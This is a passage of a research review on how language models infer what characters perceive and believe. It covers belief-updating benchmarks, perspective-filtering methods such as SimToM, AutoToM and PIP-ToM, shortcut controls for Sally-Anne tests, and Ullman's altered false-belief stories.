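The 26.7 per cent is a little harsh, because it counts a model as wrong when its repeated answers about the same cue were evenly split. Leaving out those ties raises it to 32.5 per cent, which is still low. The models accepted 83 per cent of the sufficient cues in these groups and rejected 47 per cent of the insufficient ones, so they would get both right about 39 per cent of the time if their answers to the two cues were independent. Perhaps models tend to give the same answer to both because they respond to the story more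 than to the cue.

Some apparent over-updating may be egocentric error. In the benchmark's version of the Noor story, her belief is about a pitcher of milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk in it for almond milk while she is busy. If a model answers that Noor has changed her mind, it may be giving the carton too much weight, or it may be answering from the description of the swap in its input rather than from what Noor perceived.

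The irrelevant cues help separate these explanations. In the matched groups, models reported a change for 29 per cent of the irrelevant cues and 53 per cent of the insufficient ones. Knowledge of the event could explain some of the 29 per cent. But models had the same knowledge in both cases, so the extra 24 points for insufficient cues probably come from the cues themselves. Removing the swap from the story and asking again would be a cleaner test.

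### Reasoning step by step helps some models

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of matched pairs with both answers right from 26.7 to 36.1 per cent, and 14 of the 18 models improved. The models accepted as many sufficient cues as before, but the share of insufficient cues they accepted fell from 53 to 45 per cent.

The effect of the added instruction varies widely across the benchmark. On the yes-or-no question without distraction, Qwen3-235B rose from 68 to 85 per cent, while MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 79 to 69. The top two models in the table also dropped slightly, MiniMax-M2.5 on detecting a change and Kimi-K2-Thinking on naming the belief. Some of these models already reason before they answer, so the instruction may not help them much.

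For the tasks with distraction, Chan and colleagues summarise the effect on eight models as a "filtering gain". This is the change in how often a model rejects insufficient cues minus the change in how often it accepts sufficient ones. The average gain is 4.5 points, but the measure also rises when a model accepts fewer sufficient cues. Kimi-K2-Thinking got worse at both, accepting 12.8 points fewer sufficient cues and rejecting 1.7 points fewer insufficient ones, yet its filtering gain is 11.1 points. Adding the two changes instead of subtracting them gives an average improvement of only 0.3 points. GPT-4o improved by either measure, accepting 2.3 points more sufficient cues and rejecting 9.8 points more insufficient ones.

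### How far to trust the answer key

The human scores come from three graduate students in computer science who had not worked on the answer key. Their scores for naming the belief were within 0.3 points of one another, but three people with similar backgrounds can't show how much people in general would differ. This hardly matters for the gap in naming beliefs, which is large, but it makes the eight-point gap in detecting a change less reliable as a comparison with people in general.

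Language models wrote the cues, so the wording may also reveal the answer. Chan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the cues alone. It distinguished sufficient from insufficient cues with 68 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. This need not be a flaw, because stronger evidence is naturally worded differently from weaker evidence. Wording alone does not explain the best scores, since MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 86 to 56 per cent when it was given only the cue, without the story or the initial belief.

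Some labels are open to question. One cue labelled sufficient is the sound of a milk frother at a higher pitch "associated with nut-based milk". A labelled carton seems at least as good evidence of what kind of milk someone is frothing, yet it is labelled insufficient. Models also reported a changed belief more often for the insufficient cues on which annotators had first disagreed (59 per cent) than for those on which they had agreed (43 per cent). Disputed labels can't be the main cause of over-updating, because the rate was high even where annotators had agreed.

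The question also doesn't match the answer key. The models have to predict whether the event *caused* Noor to change her belief, but the key records whether the evidence would *justify* a change. People sometimes change their minds on poor evidence, so a model that predicts Noor will do so may be marked wrong even if it is right about how people behave.

### What if Noor is only less sure?

Suppose Noor is 90 per cent sure that the pitcher contains oat milk, and the only alternative is almond milk. Suppose also that an almond-milk carton stands nearby 21 per cent of the time when the pitcher contains oat milk, and 81 per cent of the time when it contains almond milk. Once she has seen the carton, the probability of oat milk is

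$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.21}{0.9 \times 0.21 + 0.1 \times 0.81} = \frac{0.189}{0.270} = 0.7$$

The carton is almost four times as likely to be there if the pitcher contains almond milk, so Noor would be wrong to ignore it, but oat milk is still more likely. A cue would lower her confidence in oat milk from 90 per cent to below 50 per cent only if it were more than nine times as likely with almond milk as with oat, and taste could easily meet that condition. If the milk tastes of almond 2 per cent of the time when it is oat and 90 per cent when it is almond, tasting almond would lower her confidence in oat milk from 90 to 17 per cent.

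Whether Noor has "changed her belief" at 70 per cent depends on how confident someone must be to believe something. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) offers one estimate. Participants watched a character search boxes for keys and rated statements about what the character believed. The thresholds that brought the model's scores closest to these ratings were 0.75 for "believes" and 0.70 for "likely". By that standard, Noor no longer believes that the pitcher contains oat milk, though she still thinks it likely. She has lost that belief without coming to believe that the pitcher contains almond milk.

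Philosophers disagree about how confident an agent must be to believe something. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that believing something only requires thinking it likely, in which case Noor still believes it is oat milk. Clarke argues in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that the ordinary concept of belief requires more than thinking something likely.

Whether Noor changed her belief can therefore reasonably be answered "yes" or "no". But it would be wrong to say she now believes it is almond milk, since she gives that only a 30 per cent chance. The best short description is that she still thinks it is oat milk but is less sure, which isn't among the options. Chan and colleagues accept that their "no change" label can include lower confidence.

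This makes the multiple-choice answers better evidence of over-updating than the yes-or-no ones. When the cues were insufficient, models chose the old belief 24 per cent of the time, uncertainty 26 per cent and the new belief 49 per cent. Accepting uncertainty as correct would double the models' score on these items, but the models would still be wrong about half the time.

The yes-or-no results depend more on how the question is asked. In a small experiment with four models and 90 items, Chan and colleagues used more neutral wording and let the models answer that there was too little information to tell. The share of answers reporting a belief change fell from 42 to 28 per cent for insufficient cues, but also from 77 to 67 per cent for sufficient ones. The original format can also hide degrees of doubt. In its mistake about the pitcher, GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the carton might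 make Noor doubt what was in the pitcher, and concluded that she no longer believed it was oat milk. The answer key marks this as wrong, but if Noor were 70 per cent confident, it would be right by Ying and colleagues' threshold.

The right label also depends on how sure Noor was to begin with, which the yes-or-no question does not specify. If she had started at 60 per cent instead of 90, the same carton would have lowered her confidence to 28 per cent, and almond milk would have become the more likely option.

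A graded test would avoid some of these problems. Ying and colleagues compared models' ratings with people's average ratings instead of a fixed answer key. Their model, which infers beliefs from what the character sees and does, had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with 0.52 for the best version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to statements that people found quite unlikely. However, people's ratings reflect more than probability. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) suggests that people are willing to say an agent believes something only if there is evidence that the agent believes it.

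Another option is to score the size of the update, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does for models' own beliefs about scientific hypotheses. It measures updates in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Noor's odds on oat milk fall from 9:1 to 7:3, a shift of about 5.9 decibans. For comparison, 16 pieces of scientific evidence moved Claude Opus 5 an average of 1.4 decibans towards the truth and moved Qwen3 without thinking an average of 4.4. Researchers could apply this to other people's beliefs by telling a model how sure Noor was at the start and how often almond cartons stand near each kind of milk, then asking how sure she should be now.

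## Does it help to make a model do the two steps in order?

Models usually get more false-belief questions right, sometimes far more, when they have to work out what a character perceived before answering a question about what the character believes. Researchers have imposed this order with a pair of prompts (SimToM), a graph of who witnessed what (SymbolicToM) and a probability calculation (AutoToM). A newer system, PIP-ToM, adds rules about what may count as evidence. All of these methods introduce new errors, and newer models gain less from them on questions about beliefs than on those about goals.

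### Filtering the story with a prompt

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SimToM, which needs only two prompts. The first gives the model a story and asks which events Sally knows about. The second replaces the story with the model's answer and asks where Sally will look. PercepToM is similar, but the model labels who perceives each sentence, and a program then deletes the sentences Sally didn't perceive.

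SimToM raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 67 to 81 per cent and GPT-4's from 26 to 88. A plain instruction to reason step by step was enough to raise GPT-4's score to 74. On BigToM, a set of more natural stories that GPT-4 helped to write, SimToM raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 41 to 70.5 per cent, while GPT-4 scored 92 with SimToM and 93 with step-by-step reasoning.

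Using two prompts matters. When Wilf and colleagues combined both instructions in one prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell back to 59 per cent on ToMi and 51 per cent on BigToM. The model tended to answer from the real state of the world, which was still in the prompt.

SimToM assumes that a character's perspective is the story with some parts missing. That holds when a narrator reports everything, but in ordinary life a reasoner often has to infer what someone was thinking. Wilf and colleagues gave the model 30 questions based on real-world texts, including one about why someone had not returned a message. Sometimes it filled in the missing information sensibly, but at other times it made up a premise.

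The more common problem is bad filtering. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, checked GPT-3.5 Turbo's filtering on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. For 18 per cent of them it kept events the character had missed, and for 30 per cent it cut events the character knew about. In one story, Liam leaves the front yard before Owen moves a radish from a crate to a bottle. The filtered version included only Liam entering and leaving the yard. Without the sentence that put the radish in the crate, the model lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and it chose the bottle.

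To estimate how much such mistakes lowered accuracy, Wilf and colleagues paid four people to do the filtering. GPT-3.5 Turbo then scored 96 per cent on false-belief questions in both benchmarks, so most of the errors that remained under SimToM came from the filter.

### A graph for every viewpoint

SymbolicToM takes most of the filtering away from the prompt. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, have a program build one graph of the real world and further graphs of what each character believes, and what each thinks the others believe. For every sentence of the story, the program does the following:

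1. It asks a language model for the resulting state, such as "the marble is in the box", and adds a link from "marble" to "box" in the world graph.
2. It counts as witnesses all the characters connected to that link, for instance because they and the box are in the same room.
3. It removes links that the new sentence contradicts.
4. It makes the same changes in the witnesses' graphs and leaves everyone else's alone.

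To find out where Anne thinks Sally will look, the program fetches Anne's graph of Sally's beliefs, recovers the sentences behind it, and asks a language model, "Where is the marble?"

SymbolicToM held up well when Sclar and colleagues changed the structure of the stories. A version of GPT-3 trained on ToMi scored 98.5 per cent on the original questions but only 51, 68 and 32 per cent on three sets of rearranged stories. GPT-4, which had no such training, scored 58, 62 and 97 per cent on those sets without SymbolicToM and 100 per cent on all three with it. GPT-3.5 rose from 1 to 100 per cent on one set, but this is less impressive than it looks because the model alone had mostly declined to answer.

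The method requires a story in chronological order, and it assumes that anyone in a place witnesses everything that happens there. Sclar and colleagues point out that someone who is "in the USA" does not witness every event in the country. The program also makes more mistakes about which links to add and remove when the sentences are reworded.

The algorithm as they describe it also fails when Sally is at the window, watching Anne without being noticed. If the program counts Sally as a witness, it updates both Sally's own graph and Anne's graph of Sally's beliefs, so it wrongly represents Anne as knowing that Sally saw the move. If it doesn't count her, Sally's own graph is wrong. Bolander's logic avoids this by treating "Sally sees Anne" as a fact that Anne can be mistaken about.

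The other problem is that when a character enters a room, the program copies everything linked to that room into her graph. Taken literally, this rule adds the marble's new location to Sally's graph when she returns, even though the marble is inside a closed box. The error seldom shows up in ToMi's stories, but it would in the original Sally-Anne story.

### Choosing the variables and computing the probabilities

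*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the kind of equation Baker and colleagues used for the food trucks, with separate factors for perception, belief and action. Baker and colleagues worked out these factors by hand for one small world. In *AutoToM*, a language model suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable and estimates each probability, and a program then combines the probabilities.

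AutoToM also decides which variables to include. It begins with the last moment of the story and the fewest variables that could answer the question, and scores this model by

$$U = -H - \alpha\,|M|$$

*H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when all the answers are equally likely. |*M*| is the number of hidden mental variables, and α sets the penalty for each. If *U* is too low, AutoToM tries adding another variable, and if that doesn't raise *U* enough, it goes back one step in the story.

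In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey nibbles them unnoticed, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. When the model includes only the situation, her observation and her belief, it gives a 50 per cent probability that she does. The entropy is then 0.693 and the penalty for the variables is 0.04, so *U* is −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore adds her goal and her action, since putting the roses in a bouquet suggests that she doesn't think they are ruined.

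So AutoToM represents perception as coming before belief, but it doesn't have to reason in that order. Here it can work back from what Kavya does. That is an advantage over SimToM when a story doesn't make clear what someone saw.

AutoToM's weakness is that *U* rewards certainty rather than accuracy. With that threshold and two hidden variables, AutoToM would stop as soon as it assigned either answer a probability of about 64 per cent, even if that answer was wrong. It also incurs a penalty for every variable it adds, including the agent's observation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes leaves out a variable that matters, suggests irrelevant hypotheses, or misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

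With GPT-4o, AutoToM scored 88 per cent on ToMi, compared with 77 for GPT-4o alone, and 81 on MuMA-ToM, compared with 64. SimToM scored 48 on MuMA-ToM, 16 points below GPT-4o alone. Many MuMA-ToM questions depend on how one person's words and actions relate to another's, so SimToM may remove evidence needed to answer them when it cuts the episode down to what one person knows.

### PIP-ToM: whose evidence, and evidence for what?

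PIP-ToM, the system from Liao and colleagues, records what each character perceived and adds these records to a Bayesian model much like AutoToM's. PIP-ToM's input is an *event trace*, an ordered list of events that an earlier stage builds from the video and text.

An event enters an agent's store only if it passes an access gate, which requires that the agent could see it, could hear it, or carried it out. The store keeps observations, actions, utterances and memories separate, and notes how the agent learned of each event. As with Jessica's advice to Kevin, a remark is stored only as something said, so if Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, the carrot's location remains undecided.

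An item in the store may affect a judgement only if it meets three conditions:

- **Access:** the relevant agent could perceive it.
- **Source:** it is the right kind of evidence. A remark is good evidence of what someone said and weaker evidence of where the carrot is.
- **Relevance:** it bears on the particular claim. Mary's remark says little about her motive until one knows where she thought the carrot was.

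In Liao and colleagues' example, Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, although her information indicates that it is not. A system that treats her remark as fact infers that she is helping him, whereas PIP-ToM compares the remark with her information and infers that she is hindering him.

PIP-ToM uses evidence that meets the conditions to multiply each of the Bayesian model's scores by a factor. The factor is above 1 if the evidence supports the answer, below 1 if it contradicts it, and exactly 1 if the evidence is missing or unclear. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "Sally thinks the marble is in the box" and 0.4 to "in the basket", and Sally's store contains the marble going into the basket and no later move. With the strongest factors PIP-ToM normally uses for perceptual evidence, 0.45 and 2.0, the scores become 0.27 and 0.8, and the basket's share rises from 40 to 75 per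 cent. The researchers chose these factors; they are not measured probabilities. Moderately weakening or strengthening all of them changed the average score on each of two benchmarks by no more than 2 points.

The table shows Liao and colleagues' results as percentages. Hi-ToM consists of stories with questions about beliefs up to the fourth order, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks.

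| | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 63.6 | 55.7 | 32.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o with SimToM | 47.6 | 75.7 | 26.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o with AutoToM | 81.4 | 96.7 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o with PIP-ToM | 92.6 | 99.7 | 90.3 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 85.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 94.6 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 95.5 |
| People | 93.5 | 97.5 | 88.5 | not given |

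With PIP-ToM, the older GPT-4o outscores unaided GPT-5.4 in every column. But PIP-ToM uses rules written for particular types of question, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that new types may need new rules, so the scores are a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere. On MMToM-QA's belief questions, where a one-line rule would score 100 per cent, PIP-ToM settled 290 of the 300 by matching the stored evidence to the options, without Bayesian inference, and got all 290 right.

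### Moving an object behind someone's back

The test of these stores mentioned earlier is much harder to pass with a simple rule. Liao and colleagues took 50 scenarios from Hi-ToM in which a character sees an object at place A. The object then moves to B or C, and the character either has access to the move or doesn't. The four resulting versions of each scenario have the same background events, question wording and order of options. Each version has one question about where the object is and one about where the character thinks it is, making 400 questions.

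If the move was hidden, the character should still believe the object is at A, whether it went to B or C. If the move was visible, the character should believe the object is in its new location. A program that always answers with the object's real location, or always answers A, gets half the belief questions right but never gets all four versions of a scenario right.

All the systems in the table used GPT-4o.

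| | Where the object is | Where the character thinks it is | Scenarios with all four beliefs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 57% | 6% |
| AutoToM | 99% | 57.5% | 18% |
| PIP-ToM without the stores | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| PIP-ToM | 100% | 98.5% | 96% |

Without the stores, PIP-ToM scored 61 per cent overall. It got every belief right when the move was visible, but only about 22 per cent when the move was hidden. With the stores, the figures were 98 and 99 per cent.

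This comparison isolates perspective errors unusually well. The system without the stores tracked the object's location correctly. It also made no errors on the visible moves, so it could interpret the question and update a belief. It failed only on the hidden moves, where all 78 of its wrong answers gave the object's real location. It lacked only a limit on whose information it could use.

The same can't be said of GPT-4o on its own, which answered both visible versions correctly in only 42 per cent of scenarios. Naming the real place would have been right in all of them, so some of its mistakes must have had another source. AutoToM did no better overall, even though its models can include a variable for what the agent observes. Representing perception evidently doesn't guarantee that hidden facts stay out of the calculation.

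The test also doesn't measure whether a model can work out from visual input what someone sees. It starts from a written event trace with cues about who had access to what, so no model has to notice from a video that someone's back was turned. For some questions, PIP-ToM asks a language model whether an agent could observe what a sentence describes, but the prompt supplies the rule that people observe everything where they are, even inside containers. Liao and colleagues say they have not tested how well the system copes with errors in the trace. If the gate were right only 80 per cent of the time, and each error produced a wrong belief, accuracy would fall to roughly 79 per cent.

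The ordinary benchmarks barely measure what the stores do. Removing the stores lowered GPT-4o's score on belief questions by 0.7 points on MuMA-ToM and 2 points on MMToM-QA, compared with 77 points on the hidden moves. Most of those benchmark questions apparently don't require a system to keep its own knowledge separate from the character's. The score fell more, by 14 points, on MMToM-QA's goal questions.

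Liao and colleagues examined 121 errors that appeared when they removed the stores, and judged that 76 involved information the agent didn't have. The system plainly gave the real state of the world as the agent's belief in only 22 of these. More often, it used something the agent had not perceived to explain the agent's behaviour or to link an answer to the wrong object. Counting only egocentric answers would therefore miss most of these cases.

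### What a successful repair proves

Jeon and Lee improved models' answers without filtering the story. They took ToMi stories with Jung and colleagues' labels, left every sentence in place, and wrote "Liam does not know that" before each event Liam had missed. Accuracy on false beliefs rose substantially, and accuracy on true beliefs did not fall. The models could therefore disregard the events Liam had missed once the story explicitly included his ignorance of them, which makes it doubtful that filtering helps because models are unable to ignore the sentences it removes.

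Jung and colleagues' list of perceivers contained the same information and hardly helped. Perhaps models make better use of a character's ignorance when it is stated than when they have to infer it from a missing name. But the added words also make the task much easier. A program that skipped every sentence marked with them and named the last remaining location would answer correctly without tracking what Liam believes.

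Jeon and Lee turned this finding into a method, PICTURE, which prompts the model to write out what the character knows and doesn't know and then to reason step by step with the whole story still available. On FANToM's false-belief questions, GPT-4o scored 52.5 per cent alone, 79.6 with SimToM and 91.5 with PICTURE. When they added a deletion step to PICTURE, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on those questions fell from 58 to 35 per cent. They blame the strict output format that deletion requires. Another possible reason is that a model that still has the story can use it to correct a mistaken note, but can't restore a sentence that has been deleted.

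Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) conclude in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* that a repair that works shows that ordinary prompting understates what a model can achieve. It doesn't show that the model already had everything it needed, because the repair may have supplied some of it. They add that a failed repair doesn't prove that the ability is missing, since a different repair might have worked.

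One example involves a step after belief, which is predicting behaviour. Mary picks up a can of Pringles without knowing that the crisps inside are mouldy. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 99 per cent of the time that people in such stories were unaware of the problem, but it predicted their behaviour correctly only 29 per cent of the time. For example, it would expect Mary to report the mould, when she will just pay. Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63 per cent. The model had the relevant fact and was not using it, but the reminder also showed the model that the fact mattered, and the question was partly testing whether it could work that out itself.

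A model's failures can be more informative when the help it receives is known to be correct. Saxena and colleagues gave three models a table of the right beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for each of five scenes, then asked how these states were related and how they changed. Each question had seven or eight options. Accuracy was 42 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 22 for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.5 for GPT-oss-20B. Errors in identifying the separate states can't explain these scores, so the models either could not reason about the changes or could not use the table.

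By this standard, the test with hidden moves shows that separate stores are enough to repair a system that mixes up everyone's information, a fault Liao and colleagues had created themselves by removing the stores. The test doesn't show whether the same fault causes an ordinary model's errors, and GPT-4o's mistakes on the visible moves suggest that it explains at most some of them.

### Do newer models still gain?

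The gains on beliefs have shrunk for the leading models. GPT-5.4 had only 2 points left to gain on MMToM-QA's belief questions. PIP-ToM still raised GPT-5.4's score on Hi-ToM by 8.5 points, compared with 45 points for GPT-4o.

Smaller models have more to gain, but not from every method. Jeon and Lee report that SimToM raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 20 to 61 per cent on FANToM's false-belief questions but lowered it from 76 to 68 per cent on those in BigToM. PIP-ToM raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, from 48 to 85 per cent on MuMA-ToM and from 53 to 87 per cent on Hi-ToM, about level with unaided GPT-5.4.

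Longer reasoning may not substitute for making a model do the two steps in order. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that errors were concentrated in the longest responses. Those responses may have been longer because the questions were harder, but the study also found that o3 and o4-mini scored lower when made to reason harder. One possible cause, mentioned by Lei and colleagues, is that a model adopts the wrong perspective early on and builds the rest of its reasoning on it.

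Newer models gain most on questions about goals, where the order of the two steps seems to matter less. PIP-ToM raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 57 to 91 per cent on MMToM-QA's goal questions. Of those 34 points, 24 came from one type of question, in which someone looks into a container and closes it without taking anything. Gemini alone got 2 of these 75 questions right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. On the same questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1 per cent alone, 73 with PIP-ToM minus the stores that track what the person has perceived, and 85 with the complete system. Most of Qwen's improvement on these questions therefore came from the rest of PIP-ToM, which relates a person's actions to her possible goals, and only 12 points came from the stores.

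## How can one tell a model that tracks perception from one that uses shortcuts?

A model that tracks perception changes its answer about where Sally will look when the story is edited to change what she perceived, and keeps its answer when the edit doesn't affect where she will look. A model that uses a shortcut can still answer many stories correctly, so a tester needs stories for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

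Three shortcuts work well on the standard Sally-Anne story, and each has a control that exposes it:

- The model recalls the story and its published answer, "the basket". A tester can start the marble in the box instead, or write a new story.
- The model names the first location in the story. A tester can let Sally watch the marble move.
- The model names a wrong place whenever someone leaves. A tester can have Sally leave without missing anything.

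Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a subtler shortcut. A model may say that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen, where she left it, only because forks are usually in kitchens. Testing the model with a story in which she leaves it in the bedroom exposes this shortcut.

### One set of four stories

A set of four stories can mostly distinguish a model that tracks perception from one that uses shortcuts. In each story, Sally puts her marble in the basket, goes out at some point and comes back. Anne takes the marble out of the basket, then either moves it to the box or puts it back. She does this either while Sally is away or in front of Sally before Sally goes out.

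| Story | Right answer | Names the first place | Names the real place | Names a wrong place because Sally left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble moves, Sally sees | box | basket (wrong) | box (right) | basket (wrong) |
| Marble moves, Sally is away | basket | basket (right) | box (wrong) | basket (right) |
| Marble goes back, Sally sees | basket | basket (right) | basket (right) | box (wrong) |
| Marble goes back, Sally is away | basket | basket (right) | basket (right) | box (wrong) |

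A model that always names the first place, or always names the real place, answers three of the four stories correctly. A tester should therefore give credit only when all four answers in a set are right, as Liao and colleagues did in their test with hidden moves. None of these shortcuts gets all four right, and guessing does so only one time in 16.

A program that has memorised the answer "the basket" gives the same four answers as one that always names the marble's first location. Repeating the four stories with the marble starting in the box distinguishes the two programs, because the memorised answer is then wrong for three of the stories.

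A program can still pass both sets without considering what Sally perceives, by naming the place where the marble was when she went out. This rule fails if the box is made of glass, because Sally will see on her return that the marble has moved. A longer rule could allow for glass boxes too, and no finite set of stories excludes every such rule, which is the problem Povinelli and Vonk raised about chimpanzees. But each new way of seeing, hearing or missing the move lengthens the list of rules the program needs and makes the shortcut less plausible.

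Some reasoning models do answer as if they preferred the wrong place, even when the character's belief is true. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reproduces scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for the paraphrased version of ToMi. OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36 per cent of the true-belief ones. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its false-belief score rose from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent and its true-belief score fell from 65.5 to 28.5, so its average stayed at 64. But o1's true-belief score rose with longer reasoning, from 37 to 49 per cent. The scores do not show whether the wrong answers are prompted by a character's departure, by a question that seems to hint that someone is mistaken, or by something else.

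### Ullman's altered stories

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed two kinds of false-belief test about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied by changing small details in Kosinski's stories.

In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave 99 per cent probability to the answer that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave 98 per cent to the answer that John thinks the cat is in the basket. Both answers are right, but they would be wrong in Ullman's altered versions of the stories.

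| Story | Alteration | Step it tests | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | Perception | 95% |
| Bag | Sam can't read | Belief | 98% |
| Bag | A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | Belief | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Belief | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | Perception | 94% |
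| Cat | The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | Perception | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | Belief | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Perception | 99% |

Ullman did not sort the alterations by step, but most are easy to place. Four change what someone can see, or ask about a person who saw something different. The other four make clear what the character perceived and change what she should conclude from it. Sam's illiteracy is borderline, since one could also say the label looks different to someone who can't read it.

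The failure with the friend is the hardest to excuse because the story explicitly states that Sam believes what the friend said. The probabilities also barely changed from their original values. GPT-3.5 seems to have ignored the new details, as one would expect if it had matched the stories to familiar ones.

Small changes in format could affect a model's answer more than changes in meaning. When the prompt about the transparent bag asked what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the right answer. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported the opposite, apparently because of an extra space in the prompt.

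Ullman argues that a few failures of this kind should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99 per cent success at multiplication, because it has probably memorised the easy products.

### Which inference was missing?

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested language models for such weaknesses more systematically. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each correctly answered only 18.8 per cent of the questions about transparent containers, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

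*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) looked for the cause of models' errors by adding a phrase or two at a time to the stories. In one of the 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. GPT-4 was right 20 per cent of the time. Adding that anyone can see inside the container made no difference. Adding that Anna then looks at the container raised the score to 40 per cent, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90 per cent. When she recognised "what it says" instead, the score was only 27 per cent, so the gain did not come merely from the extra words.

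GPT-4 could evidently work out what Anna believes and likes once it knew what she had recognised. It failed mainly at perception inference, because it did not infer that a person reading the label on a transparent container also sees the contents. However, the successful phrase comes close to stating Anna's belief, so GPT-4 may also have been able to skip part of the second step. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent with the same phrase, so it must have had other difficulties. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise reports that spelling out what a scene implies resolves many errors on Ullman's stories.

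Alterations that look trivial can make a story harder for people too. Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues in which people did worse on altered stories, though still much better than language models. Someone who fails to picture a story's bag as transparent may still understand beliefs.

Newer models pass most of the alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* used new stories for seven of the eight alterations, so that models could not have seen them in training. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini usually answered correctly in the versions with a transparent bag, an unreadable label or a trusted informant. But in the story about a moved object, none earned credit when the object was *on* a container, and only GPT-5 earned partial credit when the containers were transparent.

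Both remaining failures concern what someone sees on returning. In one story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although he would see the flower when he walked in. The study suggests that such stories are hard because they require a mental picture of the scene. That doesn't explain why the same models could handle a transparent bag, which also has to be pictured. A better explanation may be that the models name the place where the object was when the person left, a rule that passed all four of the marble stories. The rule doesn't apply to the bag story, because nobody leaves in it.

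### When written reasoning helps and when it hurts

In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote stories by hand and altered them in up to ten ways, five of them taken from Ullman. They put 1,088 questions to six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Mixtral 8x7B, Yi 34B and DBRX. The models either answered directly or first wrote down what the character believed after each sentence. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the questions that test false-belief reasoning.

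| Alteration | Example | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A misleading label on an opaque bag | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| Untrustworthy testimony | A sister who usually lies says what is inside | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| Unrelated information | Other objects stand nearby | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| Another person's belief | The question is about someone else | 71.5 | 77.1 |
| Transparent container | The character can see the contents | 38.9 | 43.5 |
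| Late label | The character filled the container himself | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| Past pattern | The bag has always contained sweets | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| Unreadable label | The character can't read | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| Changed preposition | Mangos are on the box, not in it | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| Automatic change | Green mangos turn red without the character knowing that they do | 55.7 | 43.6 |
| Conclusion from sentiment | A gift card hints at the contents | 37.6 | 25.5 |

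Unrelated information and questions about another person hardly affected the direct answers, so not every unfamiliar wording caused the models to fail. They did worst when an alteration changed what the character could see or how much evidence a label or remark provided. No model scored above 50 per cent on all ten alterations, with or without written reasoning.

Written reasoning helped most with the lying sister and hurt most with ripening fruit and sentiment. In one sentiment story, Esther has told her parents that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. Their card says they are sure she will like her present, so she should expect truffles, although the box contains licorice.

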